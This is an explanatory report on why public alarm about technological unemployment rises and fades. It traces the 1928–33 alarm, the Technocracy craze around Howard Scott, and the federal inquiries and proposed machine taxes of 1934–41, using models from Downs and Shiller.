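# Why alarms about technological unemployment rise and fade, from the 1930s to AI

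## Technological unemployment and how alarm about it is measured

Technological unemployment is joblessness that results when a change in production methods lets firms make the same output with fewer workers. People feared it before it had that name. English textile workers were breaking machines in the 1810s, and economists of the time argued over what they called the machinery question. *What is Technological Unemployment* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025) traces the modern phrase to the American economist Sumner Slichter, who used it in the *New Republic* in February 1928, two years before John Maynard Keynes made it famous in an essay. Since then there have been several periods, mostly in the United States, when the press, officials and the public treated machines as a main cause of current or imminent joblessness. This report calls these periods alarms, and all but the present one have faded.

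How long an alarm lasts does not show whether it was right, since people can lose interest in a sound warning within a year or worry about a mistaken one for a decade.

### Three senses of the term

"Technological unemployment" covers events of very different size. It can mean that one bookkeeper loses a job when an employer buys a calculating machine. It can also mean that a whole industry or occupation shrinks while others grow. Campa (2018), in *Technological Unemployment. A Brief History of an Idea*, gives the example of American farming, which employed 41 percent of workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000 without leaving the country permanently short of jobs. In its broadest sense, the term means a lasting rise in unemployment across the economy because firms overall want less labour than people offer.

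Campa thinks nobody can seriously deny that individual workers and industries lose jobs to technology. The dispute is about the economy as a whole, and it continues partly because people seldom say what they mean by "technological unemployment". If telephone operators lose their jobs to automatic switches and later find other work, one economist can count this as proof of technological unemployment and another as evidence against it. Küsters and Schneider therefore want writers to state the scale (individual, sectoral or aggregate) and the duration. They also reserve the term for people who are looking for work, so people in a rich society who chose to work less would not count as unemployed.

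### A factory that halves its labour

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 units a week with 100 workers, each paid $600 a week. A unit costs $100, of which $60 is wages and $40 is everything else. A new machine halves the labour in each unit, so wages fall to $30 a unit. The machine adds $10, which brings the cost of a unit to $80. If the owner passes on the whole saving, the price drops by 20 percent, and the number of jobs then depends on how many more units people buy.

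| Rise in sales after the price cut | Units per week | Workers needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | −50 |
| 10 percent | 1,100 | 55 | −45 |
| 40 percent | 1,400 | 70 | −30 |
| 100 percent | 2,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 140 percent | 2,400 | 120 | +20 |

The factory keeps its workforce only if sales double. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in sales divided by the percentage fall in price. Here the price falls by 20 percent, so the break-even elasticity is 100 divided by 20, or 5, which is very high. If wages made up nearly the whole cost, the price could halve and an elasticity of 2 would be enough. In 1940 the economist Hans Staehle listed the relevant quantities: how much labour the device saves, how far that lowers costs, how far lower costs reduce the price, and how strongly demand responds.

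### Why the lost jobs might come back, or might not

When the factory cuts jobs, total employment in the economy need not fall, even if the factory sells no more than before. The fifty dismissed workers lose $30,000 a week in wages. Customers save $20,000 of that, or $20 on each of 1,000 units, and the makers and suppliers of the machine receive the other $10,000. They can all spend this money on things that other people make. Jean-Baptiste Say, a French economist who had worked in the cotton trade, set out most of this reasoning in 1803, and Marx later named it the theory of compensation. Say admitted that the dismissed workers suffer in the meantime, and suggested that governments employ them on canals and roads.

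Another reply is that machines take over particular tasks but also make possible larger and more complicated production, which brings tasks that nobody did before. Alfred Marshall made this point in his 1890 textbook. Shiller (2019), in *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradation Then and Now*, matches it to what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo now call a displacement effect, which removes tasks from workers, and a reinstatement effect, which gives them new ones.

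Both replies depend on conditions that may not hold. Compensation works only if the saving reaches someone who spends it. A monopolist may leave the price at $100 and keep the difference. If those who gain hoard the money, as people tend to in a slump, aggregate demand (total spending in the economy) falls and the new jobs do not appear. The dismissed workers must also be able to take any jobs that do appear, which may need other skills or be in another region. Norman Simler observed in 1964 that a worker laid off in a recession can find a similar post without retraining, while one whose trade has been taken over by a machine must start again, often at lower pay. Alvin Hansen had argued in 1932 that sufficiently flexible wages would make technological unemployment impossible, and that it arises from the time pay takes to adjust. Even on this view, workers could be unemployed for years if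 pay adjusts slowly.

The argument that new tasks will replace lost ones fails if old tasks vanish faster than new ones arrive, or if machines can do the new ones too. A long record supports the argument, but that record concerns machines that needed people to run them.

The English economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In the 1821 edition of his *Principles* he reversed his view, writing that replacing workers with machines is "often very injurious" to them as a class, because the capital used to build the machines may come out of the fund that pays wages.

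### Counting an alarm

Nobody can measure alarm directly, so researchers count how often related phrases appear in writing. Google's collection of scanned books gives a phrase's share of all the words printed in a year. Newspaper databases give the share of articles that contain it, and journal archives show how often scholars use it. These measure attention, meaning how much people write or talk about a subject.

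Polls measure concern, which is what people say about a risk when asked. Someone who has not thought about automation for months may still tell a pollster that it threatens jobs, so concern can stay high after attention has dropped. The wording of the question matters a good deal. When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, their answers lean towards whatever is in the news and so work somewhat like a measure of attention. A question that names a risk and asks how serious it is comes closer to measuring concern.

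Küsters and Schneider searched the full text of twelve leading economics journals, from each journal's first issue, and found "technological unemployment" in 153 articles. After reading them, they excluded 20, mostly conference programmes, stray book reviews and articles where the phrase occurred only in the title of a cited work. Among the remaining 133, use of the phrase peaked in the 1930s, tapered off into the 1950s, rose slightly in the 1960s and 1970s, and rose again after 2010. This pattern broadly agrees with what historians have written about the waves of public anxiety.

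Of the 133 articles Küsters and Schneider examined, 97 treat technological unemployment as possible in theory and only 4 deny that it is. But just 36 state or imply that it has ever happened, and 26 of those give an example, most often the United States in the 1920s or 1930s. 85 of the 133 don't define the term, and 95 don't indicate how long the joblessness lasts. Küsters and Schneider concede that the articles may agree less than they appear to. An article claiming that hand weavers lost their trade and one predicting permanent mass joblessness would both count among the 97.

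Counts like these, which track a single phrase, miss the same worry expressed in other words. In the 1960s people wrote about "automation" and "structural unemployment" (joblessness that persists because workers' skills or locations do not match the vacancies), and "automation" surges in that decade even within these 133 articles. The small rise in these counts in the 1960s may therefore understate the alarm. Raw totals also rise when journals print more articles. Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, avoids this by dividing newspaper mentions of a phrase by the total number of articles that year, though he warns that word counts capture stories poorly because so much depends on how people tell them.

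Counting mentions of technological unemployment doesn't show how much the writers cared about it. In 76 of the 133 articles, the phrase comes up only in passing. Küsters and Schneider also found that since 1980 authors have tended to use it in their opening pages, to show why a topic matters, and have discussed it less in the body. Some of the return after 2010 may therefore be economists using a public worry to introduce other work. To gauge tone, Küsters and Schneider ran the sentences containing the phrase through a language model that scores sentiment. It classed 139 as neutral, 51 as negative and 7 as positive. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average was slightly more negative in the 2000s (−0.192) than in the 1930s (−0.165), although the great spike in articles came in the 1930s, so more articles did not mean a more negative tone. The count also covers only economists, a small and unusual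 group, and leaves out what workers themselves thought.

### Two models of rise and fall

The best-known account of why public problems come and go is the issue-attention cycle of the American economist Anthony Downs. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) begins the cycle with a pre-problem stage, when a bad condition worries some experts but not the public. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which is very confident that society can solve the problem soon. Gradually, more people realise that solving it would take money and sacrifices by those who benefit from things as they are. Interest declines because some people get discouraged, others find the subject threatening, others are bored, and a newer issue is usually emerging. In the final, post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals of interest. The agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually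 survive, and the issue still gets more attention on average than it did before the public discovered it.

Downs thought only some problems go through this cycle. They tend to hurt a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, while the arrangements that cause the harm benefit a majority or a powerful few. They are also unexciting, or no longer exciting. Unemployment was one of his examples of harm to a minority, and labour-saving machines fit the second condition well because they give everybody else cheaper goods. The conditions fit a deep depression less well, because joblessness then reaches or threatens so many households that they are unlikely to lose interest in it.

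A later test of the cycle, *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), found that government organisations are most active during or just after the peak of public concern. If the same is true of concern about jobs, a new commission on automation is a sign that alarm is near or past its peak.

Shiller, a Yale economist, starts from the spread of disease. He takes a model that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927 and applies it to stories. The population divides into S, people who have not yet taken up a story; I, people who are telling it; and R, people who have stopped. With a contagion rate c and a forgetting rate r, the numbers change over time as follows:

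- dS/dt = −cSI
- dI/dt = cSI − rI
- dR/dt = rI

Each teller wins over cS new people per period, where S is the number who have yet to take up the story, and drops out at the rate r, so the number of tellers grows as long as cS is larger than r. Shiller's example has 100 people, one initial teller, c = 0.005 and r = 0.05. At the start, a teller recruits about one person every two periods and continues for twenty periods on average, so the story spreads fast. The number of tellers peaks at about 67, when only 10 people have yet to take up the story and cS equals r (0.005 × 10 = 0.05). After that, tellers drop out faster than they recruit and the story dies away, though nobody has refuted it and neither c nor r has changed.

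In his paper on machines and jobs, Shiller says more simply that a story spreads while its contagion rate exceeds its forgetting rate, then fades, and may mutate and return. The contagion rate here has to mean cS, the rate at which each teller recruits new ones, which falls as fewer people are left to recruit. His example is Robert Theobald, an advocate of guaranteed incomes who was briefly more famous than Paul Samuelson in the 1960s and is now almost forgotten.

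Multiplying c and r by the same number changes the speed of the curve but not its shape, so the same epidemic can take days or decades. The model therefore explains why an alarm should fade but cannot by itself predict when. Shiller, following the statistician David Bartholomew, also distinguishes ceasing to tell a story from forgetting it. An idea that people no longer discuss can still shape what they do and what they would tell a pollster. Shiller notes that the reach of an idea is no evidence that it is correct. He also acknowledges that hard times may produce the stories rather than result from them, and that no controlled experiment has settled the matter.

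Downs holds that attention ends when people grasp what they would have to give up to solve the problem, and Shiller that it ends when a story runs out of new listeners. A rise and fall in a word count would fit either account, as well as a simpler one in which hiring recovered and people no longer had a reason to worry. To tell these explanations apart, one has to ask the same questions about every alarm. What set it off, such as a new machine, a slump or a book? Who spread it, and what did they stand to gain? What did the evidence show about jobs, at the time and afterwards? What ended it? What laws, agencies, statistics or half-remembered ideas did it leave behind that people could draw on in the next alarm?

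## 1928 to 1933: the first alarm and the Technocracy movement

Americans began to worry about machines taking their jobs when the economy was still growing and unemployment was low. The unemployment rate was 3.9 percent in 1927, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). That year James J. Davis, the Secretary of Labor, gave a speech about workers displaced by machinery. He said that one man with an automatic bottle machine now did the work of 41, and that a new way of rolling steel sheet had six times the capacity of the old one. Davis insisted that he was not an alarmist, because new industries had always absorbed such workers in the end. But he thought machines were now arriving faster than new industries, and he asked whether they would create "a permanent jobless class". He also credited recent limits on immigration with sparing the country something much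 worse.

That October, The New Republic's left-leaning editors used the Federal Reserve's employment index to estimate, in *Victims of the Machine* (1927), that factories had about 10 percent fewer operatives than in 1919. Railways, mines and farms were losing workers too, and the editors doubted that shops and building firms had taken on so many people. They could not prove it because the country had no reliable count of the unemployed, which they blamed on the lack of public labour exchanges. Employers had opposed such exchanges.

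New statistics strengthened the worry. *Sumner Slichter and Emil Lederer* (Katselidis, Vouldis and Michaelides, 2010) lists four sets of productivity figures that appeared in the United States between May and July 1927. Two came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, one from a census monograph, and one, covering manufacturing, farming, mining and railways, from the Department of Commerce. In some industries they showed output per worker rising while employment fell. The unions had helped bring about these figures. The Bureau had dropped its productivity project in 1924 for lack of money and staff, and revived it in 1926 after the American Federation of Labor decided to tie its wage demands to productivity.

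### Slichter, Clark and a new phrase

Slichter, then at Cornell University, gave the worry its name in an article in *The New Republic* on 8 February 1928. He warned that industrial progress would keep raising unemployment unless somebody took remedial measures. Lauck (1929), in *The New Industrial Revolution and Wages*, quotes the accompanying editorial. The editors agreed with Slichter that much of the unemployment at the time came from better methods and had little to do with the business cycle. They accepted the economists' usual reply that higher productivity helps workers in the long run, but added that the short run "may continue for years".

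On 26 February 1928 the *New York Times* ran a report by Evans Clark headlined "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands". Clark used charts of output and employment to argue that Americans could now make more than they could consume. "More and more the finger of suspicion points to the machine," he wrote. History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History* calls this overstated, since only 4.2 percent of workers were unemployed.

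Clark's readers did not have that figure, which economists worked out later. Estimates of unemployment at the start of 1928 ranged from 1,874,050, by the Department of Labor, to 4 million, by the Labor Bureau, Inc., a private firm in New York. Lauck thought the Department's figure absurdly low. With estimates so far apart, a reader could reasonably believe that machines had thrown millions out of work.

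The phrase "technological unemployment" caught on quickly. In November 1928, Ebert wrote in the union magazine *Labor Age* that somebody had invented it to describe the new conditions. The article, *Man vs Machine Enter the Mechanical Salesman* (Ebert, 1928), was about vending machines. Ebert doubted the promise that the machines would "release" sales staff for other work, since he thought workers generally held on to the jobs they had.

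### What *Recent Economic Changes* added

The best contemporary evidence is *Recent Economic Changes in the United States*, a survey of the economy since the war, published in 1929 some months before the stock market crash. A committee that Herbert Hoover had chaired as Secretary of Commerce commissioned the survey, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, carried it out. The economist Wesley Mitchell drew the findings together in the closing chapter, *A Review*.

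Mitchell tried to find out what had happened to the workers whom factories no longer needed. He estimated that manufacturing employed 825,000 fewer people in 1927 than in 1920. In that time, the number of unemployed people who still looked to factories for work rose by 240,000. The other 585,000, or 71 percent, had therefore moved to other occupations, in places such as garages, shops, hotels and offices. Mitchell warned that taking up a new occupation did not guarantee a job in it. The economy had added perhaps 4.5 million wage earners outside farming, while the number of people looking for such work had grown by about 5.1 million, so unemployment had risen by more than 650,000.

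Whether machines caused that rise is less clear, because the result depends on the years compared. Mitchell put unemployment at 5.1 percent of non-farm employees in 1920, 5.2 percent in both 1923 and 1926, and 6.3 percent in 1927, when there was a mild recession. Unemployment in good years had therefore barely changed after several years of fast mechanisation, and the increase came with the recession. Mitchell described his figures as minimum estimates with wide margins of error. They also do not show how long people were out of work or what their new jobs paid.

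Mitchell gave a similar warning about productivity. Lewis Corey, a Marxist writer, put output per worker 42.5 percent higher in 1927 than in 1919 in manufacturing, and 40.5 percent higher in mining. Mitchell thought such comparisons looked sensational largely because factories had been unusually inefficient in 1919. He accepted that the gains were real but doubted that anyone could show they were faster than in earlier spurts.

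The Committee on Recent Economic Changes (1929) was fairly optimistic. It said that the growth of "mass services", such as travel, entertainment, education, insurance and restaurants, had saved the country from "a critical unemployment problem". But it asked for continuing attention to what it called the newer problem of technological unemployment. Time magazine summed up the report as "1929 and All's Well".

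Although Slichter had launched the phrase, his 1929 article described unemployment as mainly a matter of prices. When wages rose relative to the cost of capital goods, employers had a reason to replace workers, and some would have lost their jobs even if nobody had invented a new device. By 1932, as Katselidis and colleagues show, he treated labour-saving inventions as the fundamental cause and slow-moving wages as the reason displaced workers did not find new jobs. The main change between the two articles was in the state of the economy. He proposed a "dismissal wage", which employers would pay to each worker they permanently laid off. A firm that faced paying someone $200 or $300 might prefer to retrain or move them.

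### Keynes's "temporary phase of maladjustment"

*Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930), the essay that made the term "technological unemployment" famous, was partly an attempt to calm people down. Keynes first gave it as a talk to small societies in 1928, expanded it into a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, and published it that October, during the slump.

Keynes defined technological unemployment as unemployment that arises because people discover ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it "a new disease", but "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He expected the standard of life in progressive countries to be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, which requires growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. On this view, displaced workers were a sign that society was getting richer faster than it could reorganise itself.

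Keynes blamed the slump on machines and also on the world's banking system, which he thought kept interest rates too high. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* he imagined three-hour shifts and a fifteen-hour week to share out the little work that remained, rather than a return to full-time work for everyone. He considered the maladjustment temporary because he expected people to learn in time to live with less work.

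He did not estimate how long the phase would last, which matters to anyone who loses a job during it. The German economist Emil Lederer later remarked that human life is temporary too, so an economist cannot dismiss a hardship by showing that it will pass.

Keynes's essay had hardly prepared readers for the scale that unemployment soon reached. *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (Adair, 1970) reproduces estimates that 3.25 to 4 million Americans were out of work in March 1930 and 11.25 to 12.5 million in March 1932. Officials and economists took up the new term "technological unemployment". In 1931 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) published an advisory committee's report whose second part covered the subject, and by early 1933 Time's *Letters, Jan. 9, 1933* (1933) could list studies by half a dozen economists. The public took little interest in this work but was excited by Technocracy.

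### Technocracy, June 1932 to January 1933

Technocracy was a proposal to have engineers and scientists run the economy. Its spokesman, Howard Scott, had belonged to a short-lived group called the Technical Alliance in 1920 and 1921. The group's prospectus listed Thorstein Veblen, an economist who wanted technicians to take control of industry from its owners. Scott spent the next decade in Greenwich Village, running a small paint and floor polish business and lecturing anyone who would listen on the energy basis of civilisation. In April 1930 he and a few associates set up an Energy Survey of North America at Columbia University, where Walter Rautenstrauch, the head of industrial engineering, had taken an interest. A relief committee supplied 20 to 30 unemployed draftsmen, and the survey team planned 3,000 charts of production, employment and energy use over the previous century.

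Scott argued that machines running on fuel and electricity did more of the work every year, so firms needed fewer and fewer people. People without wages could not buy what the machines made. Under the "price system", the Technocrats' name for an economy run on money and profit, unemployment would therefore keep rising until the system collapsed. The Technocrats proposed to measure all goods by the energy needed to make them and to give everyone an equal income in energy certificates. They thought that people would then need to work about twelve and a half hours a week for twenty years. Keynes had predicted a similar working week, but he expected it to come about on its own under the price system.

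The public first heard of these ideas on 15 June 1932, when Scott addressed the American Statistical Association in New York. On 6 August the *New York Times* reported that the group had finished about 150 charts, and that those running up to 1920 had pointed to a depression starting in 1930, a year later than the actual one. Five days later a *Times* editorial mildly suggested that Scott was going beyond his competence in predicting the end of the system. In September the editors of *The Nation*, a left-wing weekly, praised the work as a first step towards "a genuine revolutionary philosophy for America". A magazine under the former presidential candidate Al Smith followed with an article in November, and by then bankers and businessmen were inviting Scott to one dinner party after another.

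In December the subject was suddenly everywhere, even in sermons and radio comedy. A West Coast press sold 10,000 copies of a pamphlet in two days and another 40,000 in two weeks. The Technocrats' claims were easy to repeat. *Time* reported their claims that one new machine made 442 light bulbs a minute and replaced 10,000 men, and that 4,000 men with the best equipment could have planted the whole American wheat crop of 1929. Scott even said, in an article prepared under his supervision for the January *Harper's*, that technology "has swept away the human worker".

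Meanwhile, reporters had begun to investigate Scott. He liked to tell friends that he had won a football game for Notre Dame, and associates had believed that he held a doctorate from a technical university near Berlin. An inquiry by the *New York Herald Tribune* undermined these stories. Professors at Ohio State University withdrew as sponsors of his lecture there.

On 13 January 1933 Scott spoke to about 400 bankers, industrialists, economists and artists at the Hotel Pierre in New York, in a speech broadcast on national radio. He had a chance to answer his critics and explain the Technocrats' plans, but he groped for words and announced that Technocracy had "no theory of the assumption of power". He later claimed that somebody had drugged him. Charles Bonner, a leader of a later branch of the movement, told the sociologist Henry Elsner about thirty years later that the evening was the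 crisis point, and that Scott's delivery did more damage than anything he said.

Columbia cut its ties within days. On 18 January the university's president, Nicholas Murray Butler, denied any academic connection and said that Columbia had only given the group space to work. On 24 January the *Times* reported on its front page that Rautenstrauch and three other leading members had resigned from the group, and that the survey would continue at Columbia on a "scholarly basis" without Scott. On 29 January the newspaper ran an article headlined "Technocracy Cult Now Is On The Wane". Three days later Bruce Bliven wrote in *The New Republic* that the craze was about over and would soon join miniature golf, mah-jong and the dodo.

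### The press counts

Adair used the *New York Times* index to plot how many articles the newspaper published on Technocracy in each month of 1932 and 1933. The number rose and fell steeply. Magazine articles followed the same pattern slightly later, which Adair attributes to magazines taking longer to produce.

For the five weeks from Christmas 1932, Elsner sorted the *Times* and *Detroit News* articles that took a side on Technocracy into those for it and those against it.

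| Week | *Times*: for | *Times*: against | *Detroit News*: for | *Detroit News*: against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–31 December | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 1–7 January | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 8–14 January | 6 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 15–21 January | 3 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| 22–28 January | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 38 | 6 | 19 |

Articles against Technocracy outnumbered those in favor by about two to one in the *Times* and three to one in the *Detroit News*. They were already ahead in the last week of December, while excitement was still growing. Hostile articles therefore added to the boom as well as helping to end it, because each one brought Technocracy to more readers. In the *Times*, the share of articles against it rose from 63 percent in the three weeks up to 14 January to 72 percent in the two weeks after. That change is modest for a speech that witnesses remembered as a disaster, and it is based on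 a small number of articles.

The two newspapers also lost interest at different times. The *Detroit News* printed eight partisan articles in the week of the speech, three the next week and one the week after. The *Times* reached its highest weekly count, fifteen, in the last week of the tally, and the next day announced that the cult was on the wane. The quarrel between Columbia and Scott was local news in New York, which probably kept the story going there for an extra two weeks.

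### Why the coverage collapsed

Some critics challenged the Technocrats' figures. John H. Van Deventer, editor of the trade magazine *Iron Age*, checked the Energy Survey's claims. According to Simon Fraser University's *Denouement*, Scott had said that a flour mill worker produced 30,000 barrels a day, when the true figure was 500. Scott had also said that output per worker in the iron industry had grown 650-fold in fifty years, but Van Deventer found that it had grown 23-fold. Temple's *Technocracy* (1944), a hostile Marxist account, gives a similar example. Scott had described a machine that laid eight miles of road a day with two workers, but left out the 35 or so trucks needed to feed it and the large gang of labourers who built the feeder lanes.

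Errors of this size hurt the Technocrats more than they would have hurt other reformers, because the Technocrats claimed authority on the grounds that they, unlike politicians, measured things. The American Engineering Council accused them of unprofessional conduct and questionable data, and by 28 January Science News had reported the rejection in *Organized Engineers Repudiate Technocracy* (1933). The corrections did not disprove the underlying trend, though. A 23-fold rise in output per worker is still enormous, and Temple, who thought Scott a quack, considered it plain that machines were displacing labour. Scott's mistakes about flour gave people who had lost jobs to machines no reason to stop worrying.

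Scott's own conduct explains more of the timing. He was the movement's only well-known voice, and most newspapers took him seriously because of Columbia's name. Within two weeks in January, he failed in front of a national audience and lost his connection to the university. His effect is hard to separate from that of the errors, because the people who resigned objected to Scott's statements, some of which were the errors.

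Temple believed that Technocracy "choked off" when the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of relief and reform, began to draw attention. But the *Times* had announced the decline five weeks before Roosevelt took office on 4 March 1933, so the New Deal probably did not cause it. The New Deal may well explain why the excitement did not return that spring, since the government was now doing something about unemployment and reporters had much else to write about. It also moved the question of machines and jobs into federal inquiries, where it stayed for the rest of the decade.

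The story may have faded because most people had already heard it, as in Shiller's epidemic model. Bliven joked that publishers were bringing out a book on Technocracy every day, and two on busy days. A subject that gets into every newspaper, magazine and pulpit within a month has few new listeners left. The drop in Detroit fits this account, but it fits equally well if editors there decided that a man Columbia had disowned was no longer news. The counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

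Press interest in the best-known theory of why machines caused unemployment collapsed just as unemployment reached its worst, so a recovery in jobs cannot explain the loss of interest. Estimates for March 1933 put between 13.6 and 16 million Americans out of work, up from a year earlier.

### Were machines to blame?

Apart from his manner and his arithmetic, Scott's theory was weak on its main point. American factories did produce more with fewer people in the 1920s, but after 1929 output collapsed. Adair cites figures showing that by 1932 income from manufacturing was as low as in 1913, and income from construction was the lowest since 1908. Falling prices account for part of this, but firms were also selling far less, and they laid people off for that reason. They would have done so even with the machines of 1913.

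Mitchell's figures put unemployment at 5.2 percent in 1926, and most of the workers who had lost factory jobs had moved to other occupations. Both facts count against the answer a Technocrat could give, that customers had stopped buying because machines had already taken their wages. For that to be true, lost factory jobs would have had to bring down the whole economy within three years.

Dugald Jackson, head of electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a different reply in March 1933. In *The End of Drudgery*, Jackson (1933) pointed out that the factory week had fallen from 84 or even 90 hours to between 40 and 48, so workers had taken some of the labour saved as free time. This is a fair point about the previous century, but it did little for people who were out of work in 1933.

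The alarm of 1928 therefore had better evidence behind it than the one of December 1932, although far fewer people noticed it. Slichter and Clark described a trend then under way in factories, but they overstated how much unemployment it caused. Scott used the same trend to explain a slump that had mostly other causes.

### Membership after the headlines

Technocracy kept its followers long after newspapers had lost interest. According to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*, as many as a quarter of a million people may have belonged to Technocracy clubs in early 1933. The movement then split into Scott's organisation, Technocracy Inc., and a rival Continental Committee on Technocracy. In July 1933 a New Zealand newspaper reprinted a *New York Times* item, *Technocrats Today*, in which the Committee claimed 250,000 members in more than seventy local units, an average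 of about 3,500 per unit. The Committee's headquarters was the only source for the claim.

Adair, who studied the surviving organisation from the inside in Vancouver, dates its greatest membership to between 1938 and 1940, "as nearly as can be determined". If so, committed membership peaked at least five years after press attention did. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate of a quarter of a million members in 1933, but the two estimates probably count different things. People who joined a local club during the craze may never have paid dues or attended twice. Members of Technocracy Inc. in 1939 were more committed, wearing grey suits, driving grey cars and waiting for the price system to collapse.

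In 1942 the organisation regained public attention with a newspaper advertising campaign that, according to Temple, cost $100,000. Five years later a *New Yorker* writer came across Scott's followers and described them with amused nostalgia as a relic of the Depression.

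## 1934 to 1941: federal inquiries, machine taxes and the war

The worry about machines outlasted Technocracy because production recovered faster than jobs. Labour-saving machines were a poor explanation for unemployment in 1932, when factories stood idle for lack of orders. By the mid-1930s factories were busy again but millions of people were still out of work, which was much closer to what the Technocrats had predicted. Fledderus and van Kleeck (1944) recalled in *Technology and Livelihood* that employment lagged behind production until 1937 and that people heard the phrase "technological unemployment" more and more. Fortune's *How Can the U.S. Achieve Full Employment?* (1939) put private employment outside farming at 27.7 million in 1932 and 34.6 million in 1937, and reported a loss of more than two million jobs in 1938, after a new recession had begun.

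Senior officials publicly blamed machines for unemployment. Roosevelt told a press conference in 1935 that, because of mechanisation, an immediate return to 1929 production levels would give jobs to only about 80 percent of the unemployed. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, wrote in 1937 that many of the unemployed "may never get jobs again". *The Media is the Measure* (Alexopoulos and Cohen, 2009) quotes both men and counts the *New York Times* articles that used the phrase "technological unemployment". There were 13 in the 1920s, 355 in the 1930s and 63 in the 1940s. These decade totals don't show how many of the 355 appeared after the Technocracy craze.

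The standard unemployment estimates for 1933 to 1943 count people on federal work-relief programmes as unemployed. Darby's *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid* calls this a major conceptual error. Counting them as employed makes the recovery look a good deal stronger. But private employers had not hired these people, so the correction would have done little to reassure Wallace.

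### The National Research Project

In December 1936 the largest relief programme, the Works Progress Administration (WPA), began to study how machines were affecting jobs. Its National Research Project surveyed more than 700 factories, collected the work histories of over 20,000 people and used the personnel records of some 400,000 railway workers. For each industry the staff measured output, employment and output per worker, then looked for the causes of any change. They asked some factories what their new machines had cost, to estimate how much labour had gone into building the machines.

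The project did not try to count the technologically unemployed. Its associate director, Irving Kaplan, explained why in the Works Progress Administration's *The Research Program of the National Research Project* (1937). Suppose a coal mine installs a loading machine and lays off some of the men who loaded by hand. If the mine would otherwise have closed, the machine saved the jobs of everyone who stayed. It may also have caused job losses at a rival mine that never bought one.

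Kaplan then imagined nine displaced workers. The plant keeps two of them but lays off somebody else to make room for one. Another two find jobs at other firms, one opens a grocery, one peddles shoelaces, one falls ill and one goes on holiday. Only the ninth is looking for work and so clearly counts as technologically unemployed.

Kaplan thought that unemployment across the economy would rise unless output grew fast enough to offset the labour that new methods saved and also to employ the people who joined the labour force. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units, and ten years later output per worker is 20 percent higher and 110 people want jobs. Making 100 units now takes only 83 workers, which leaves 27 people without work. Output has to reach 132 units to employ all 110. By 1940 the American economy had regained its 1929 output, but by this reasoning it could still have high unemployment even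 if machines had not caused the slump.

Kaplan also observed that firms usually bought machines to expand or defend their sales, and often kept their workers at the time but could cut them later, when production fell. This makes it hard to separate jobs lost to machines from jobs lost to falling production, since a worker dismissed in 1938 might have been replaced by a machine installed in 1936. Machines now rarely replaced a whole process suddenly, though Kaplan named glass and cigars as exceptions. At least 56,000 cigar-making jobs disappeared between 1921 and 1935, according to a book by the historian Amy Sue Bix, excerpted by Econlib, but people were also smoking fewer cigars.

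According to Alexopoulos and Cohen, the project's staff accepted in some reports that new machinery seemed to displace workers at individual firms. They warned against applying this to the whole economy, because a study of one factory leaves out the people who build and repair its machines.

*Unemployment and increasing productivity* (Weintraub and Posner, 1937) presented some of the project's work as part of a larger report on technological trends by the National Resources Committee, a federal planning body. According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, Roosevelt took the 450,000-word report on a weekend cruise and then approved its publication.

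### Roosevelt's message and the 1940 hearings

In his January *Annual Message to the Congress*, Roosevelt (1940) said that production was back to 1929 levels but that the country still had not found work for "the surplus of our labor" that industrial efficiency had created. He called the task "finding jobs faster than invention can take them away". He blamed machines, but his remedy was a larger national income, which he called the only sure way to take up the slack. He also rejected what he called the European solution of employing people to build up excessive armaments.

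That April the Temporary National Economic Committee held fifteen days of hearings on technology. Congress had set up the committee in June 1938 to study the concentration of economic power, with members from both houses and six federal agencies. They wanted to know who gained from new machines and whether mechanisation favoured large companies. The evidence included continuous steel mills that left ghost towns behind, dial telephones that displaced operators around Boston, and machines that took over clerical work (Temporary National Economic Committee, 1941). Witnesses also discussed who should pay when workers lost their jobs, including through the dismissal wage that Slichter had proposed.

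Farming shows how hard it was to measure the number of jobs lost to machines. One cotton planter bought tractors and cultivators and got rid of 130 of the estate's 160 sharecropping families. Nationally, according to Bix, farm employment fell from 12.2 million in 1909 to 10.6 million in 1939, while the number of tractors rose from 10,000 to 1.3 million. By the most conservative estimates, each tractor saved 150 hours of labour a year. At that rate, the tractors replaced only about 100,000 people working 2,000 hours a year, but farm employment fell by 1.6 million. Either the estimate was far too low or most of the lost jobs disappeared for other reasons.

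Lorwin and Blair (1941) wrote the monograph *Technology in our economy* for the committee. The committee finished its work in April 1941, when defence orders were already drawing attention away from technological unemployment.

### Limiting and taxing machines

The federal government had tried to restrain machinery directly under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which let industries write binding codes of conduct. By July 1934, 36 of 280 codes restricted new machinery or productive capacity. The steel code banned expansion, and most of the others required approval or a recommendation from the body that ran the code. Other rules capped the hours firms could run their machines. These limits also protected existing firms from new competitors, so fear for jobs was probably not the only motive. The Supreme Court struck down the act in 1935.

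Another idea was to let firms mechanise but tax them for it. In 1940 Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming, who chaired the Temporary National Economic Committee, introduced a bill to tax employers who used relatively little labour and reward those who used more. Congress did not pass it.

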